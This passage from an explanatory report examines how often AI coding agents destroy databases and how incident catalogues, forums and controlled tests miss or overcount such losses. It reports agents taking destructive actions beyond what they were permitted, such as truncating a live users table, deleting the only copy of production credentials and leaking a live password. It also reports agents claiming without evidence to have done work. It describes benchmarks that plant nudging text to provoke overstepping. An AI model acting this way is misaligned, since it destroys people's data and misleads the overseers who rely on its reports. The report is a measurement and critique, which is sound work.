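People usually notice when a live app stops working, but an app can keep running with empty tables, as Wisp's did. A loss in a test database or a rarely used table may go unnoticed for longer. The GitHub study includes a developer who learned only after six months, from a bill for $2,400, that Claude Code had set up an expensive database for 35 MB of data. No data was lost in that case, but it shows how long an agent's mistake can go undetected in a system that appears to work. In 86 of the 547 issues,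 an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and a user who believes an agent's reassurance has little reason to check the data.

Tracing a loss is harder without a record of the commands. Wisp needed the session transcript to prove that its agent was responsible. Al Hasan and Biswas found that public issues rarely include such records, so they tried to separate the model's mistakes from faults in the surrounding software for only 15 issues. Two of the Railway users who wiped their databases didn't say what ran the command. If an agent did, those losses are missing from every count of agent failures.

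Posting is the step with the least evidence, and most cases may drop out of the record there. A company with paying customers has good reasons to keep a deletion quiet, and a developer who restores a backup in ten minutes has little to write about. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their sample probably underrepresents businesses and problems that teams solved internally. Cyera might have learned of private cases from its customers, but its count excludes them because all 7,246 records came from public sources.

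Some second-hand evidence suggests that private cases exist. In *Poll*, a post on a programming blog, Herb Sutter reported regularly hearing "across companies and industries" of agents that misbehaved, including some that unexpectedly deleted production data. Sutter wrote this in the week that PocketOS's loss was spreading online, and invited readers to say anonymously whether they had seen an agent do harm or heard about it directly from a witness. Only people who vote can see the results, which couldn't provide a rate anyway because readers who knew of an incident were more likely to answer, and five colleagues who had all heard about one deletion could each report it.

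Public posts can be hard to find. Guitarfire's thread about an emptied Supabase database is titled *Critical Bug Report*, so a search of titles for "database" would miss it. Even Yan's study of GitHub issues left hundreds of promising ones unread.

### Which of the 16 cases reached a catalogue

Two public catalogues try to cover AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which editors turn into numbered entries. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles. At least four of the 16 cases are in the AI Incident Database, and at least three are in the OECD monitor.

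| Case | AI Incident Database | Reports attached there | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Incident 1152 | 5 | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Incident 1424 | 2 | Yes |
| PocketOS | Incident 1469 | 3 | Yes |
| Supabase site | Incident 1676 | 3 | None found |
| The other 12 | None found | | None found |

The last row is less certain than the others. A search of most of the database's list for *Claude Code* found no entry for the 87 dropped tables or for Wisp, and the list for *LLM-integrated code assistants* has none of the other missing cases. But an editor could have filed a case under another heading.

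All four catalogued cases had already attracted attention before they were catalogued. Lemkin and Crane posted to large audiences on X, and Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* reported that PocketOS's story went viral there. Grigorev's post reached Hacker News and the technology press, and the Supabase developer's Reddit post led to articles in two languages. None of the cases known only from a product's forum were catalogued.

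The OECD monitor collects news, so it misses any forum thread that no journalist picks up. The AI Incident Database is more open. Its entry on DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, includes Grigorev's own post as a report. Another entry, with only one report, lists a Reddit user as the victim of an agent that deleted about 48,000 project files. Per_Swede's reset and the `meteor reset` case could presumably have been included too if anyone had submitted them.

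The catalogues almost certainly contain less than a quarter of all losses. They are missing 12 of the 16 cases, and those 16 came from searches of the public web, so every one had already passed the earlier steps. A deletion that a company discussed only in a private chat is missing from both the catalogues and the 16 cases, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

The overlap between the two catalogues can't give a reliable estimate of the total number of losses, because the same news coverage puts a case in both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, count the marked fish in a second catch, then multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of fish in both. The method works only if being in one catch doesn't make a fish more likely to be in the other. Of the cases above, one catalogue has four and the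 other has three, all of which are also in the first. The formula therefore gives 4 × 3 ÷ 3, or four losses in total, which is far too low because the table already lists 16.

The catalogues also contain at least one well-publicised database loss that isn't among the 16. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, on 13 July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for seed data (made-up records for testing an app locally). The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which sent `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE` to the live database, hosted by Neon, because the project's setting for the test database contained the live one's address.

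Deleu and RealWorldDev had the same accident with Laravel's tests, but here an agent started the tests. The account rests on Lemos's report and a screenshot in which the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes the screenshot. Like the Replit agent's confession, the model's text can guide an investigation, but it is not a log of what happened. Still, a test suite and a wrong address explain the loss without guesses about the agent's motives.

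### How the record can exaggerate

Counting news reports instead of events would inflate the total. The AI Incident Database lists 13 reports for the four catalogued cases above, and several repeat the same posts. The three reports about the Supabase site are a pseudonymous Reddit post and two later write-ups of it, so all three rely on one source.

Even careful cataloguers disagree about what counts as one event. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July 2026, and complaints about deleted data followed within days. The AI Incident Database made one entry for Lemos's database and another for the investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder, and attached some of the same news articles to both. eWeek describes a third user, Kudish, who lost files and recovered them from backups. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers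 several users' losses in a single record. Anyone who merged these lists without reading the entries would count some losses twice.

A catalogue entry also doesn't mean anyone has verified the story. The AI Incident Database marks unverified claims with words such as "reportedly" and "alleged". The OECD monitor's summaries are less careful because AI writes them. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* says Grigorev lost the data but omits that AWS restored it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also omits the recovery of PocketOS's data. Someone relying on these records would count three lasting losses when there were probably none.

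Some posts may blame an agent for something it didn't do, since users can mistake the cause, as RealWorldDev did in first blaming a Laravel upgrade. Confirmation from a company helps, but it rarely covers everything. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files. OpenAI found that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off its sandbox and automatic review. This is good evidence that the model deleted some users' files, but it doesn't confirm Lemos's database loss. There may also have been many more deletions than the handful of reports OpenAI investigated.

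Missing cases probably affect the total more than duplicates do, because a patient reader can find and remove duplicates, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, but can't count losses that users never reported.

Trends are a separate problem, because the number of reports depends on how many people use agents and how readily they post. Suppose an agent's popularity grows tenfold in a year:

| | Earlier month | Later month, same agents | Later month, safer agents |
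|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Losses per 10,000 users | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Losses | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of losses that users post | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Public reports | 2 | 20 | 20 |

In the middle column, reports have multiplied by ten although each user faces the same risk as before. In the last column, the risk per user has halved, but people have become more willing to post, perhaps after reading about a famous case. The public record looks identical in both. (Heavier use complicates this further, since a user who runs ten times as many commands may lose data more often even if each command has become safer.)

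Cyera argues that its curve reflects the growing freedom people give agents, but it could equally reflect the growing number of people using them. The doubling in failures reported on GitHub between June and July 2025 also has several possible explanations. News coverage of Lemkin's loss in the second half of July may have prompted other people to complain, but more users or more dangerous agents could also account for the increase. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many sessions took place each month. The agents' makers could find out, but neither count includes those figures.

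### What controlled tests can add

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by running agents themselves and recording every action. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in a sandbox. They called a run overeager if the agent changed something or read something sensitive without the user's permission.

In one example, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and a third, `.env.old`, is the only copy of an app's production credentials, including the address of its database. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted `.env.old` as well. A benchmark that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have given all of them full marks.

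Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI were overeager 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the agent and the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing, was overeager 0.2% to 4.5% of the time. The software around the model made a large difference, with rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranging from 1.1% to 27.7% across agents.

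The test also helps show whether written instructions work, which the public reports can't. Qu and colleagues made two versions of each scenario, identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in none of the scenarios they compared when the paragraph was included, and in 17.1% when it was removed. The statistical test they report implies that only about 13 scenarios changed, which is a small number to draw conclusions from. But removing the paragraph also raised the rate of overstepping by roughly 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they tested in more than one agent.

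A clear statement of permission therefore prevented many oversteps in the test. This is consistent with the `meteor reset` case, where the agent broke a ban that named the command. A paragraph in a short request is also probably easier for a model to follow than a rule it read hours earlier in a long session.

A follow-up test, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. It combined four agents with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.5% were overeager. The rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands had looked the safest of the four agents in *Overeager Coding Agents*, so a rate from one of these tests isn't a reliable guide to an agent's behaviour in general.

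The figures in *SNARE* are high partly because the software searches for scenarios in which agents overstep. It starts with many types of scenario and gives more of the remaining runs to those that lead a given agent to overstep. Suppose an agent oversteps in 5% of runs of one type and 40% of another. If the two types get equal numbers of runs, the overall rate is 22.5%. If the second type gets 90% of the runs, the rate is 36.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. *SNARE* limits this effect by setting a minimum and a maximum number of runs for each type of overstep, but it also adds text or files meant to nudge the agent towards overstepping. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the result unsuitable as an estimate of how often agents overstep in daily work.

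The scenarios in *Overeager Coding Agents* are also a selected group. The researchers tested each one with three scripts that imitated a cautious, a moderate and a careless agent, and kept it only if the careless script fell into traps that the cautious one avoided. This excludes tasks with nothing to damage, which make up a lot of ordinary programming. They also ran the agents with approval prompts disabled, so no user had a chance to refuse a command.

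Most oversteps in these tests aren't database losses either. In one *SNARE* scenario, the user asks for help moving an old database to a new schema, and all four agents copy the live connection string into a file. This deletes no data, but it leaves a production password in the project, much like the one Wisp's agent later picked up.

Estimating how often agents destroy data in real use requires multiplying three numbers: the share of tasks in which the agent could destroy a database that somebody needs, the chance that it oversteps in such a task, and the chance that the overstep destroys the data. The tests give a rough idea of only the second number. Suppose agents overstep in 10% of such tasks, and one overstep in ten destroys data. If an agent could destroy a needed database in one task in 1,000, agents cause one loss per 100,000 tasks. If it could do so in one task in 100,000, they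 cause one per 10 million. The test score would be the same in both cases, and public reports can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth, because hardly anyone posts about a session in which the database survived.
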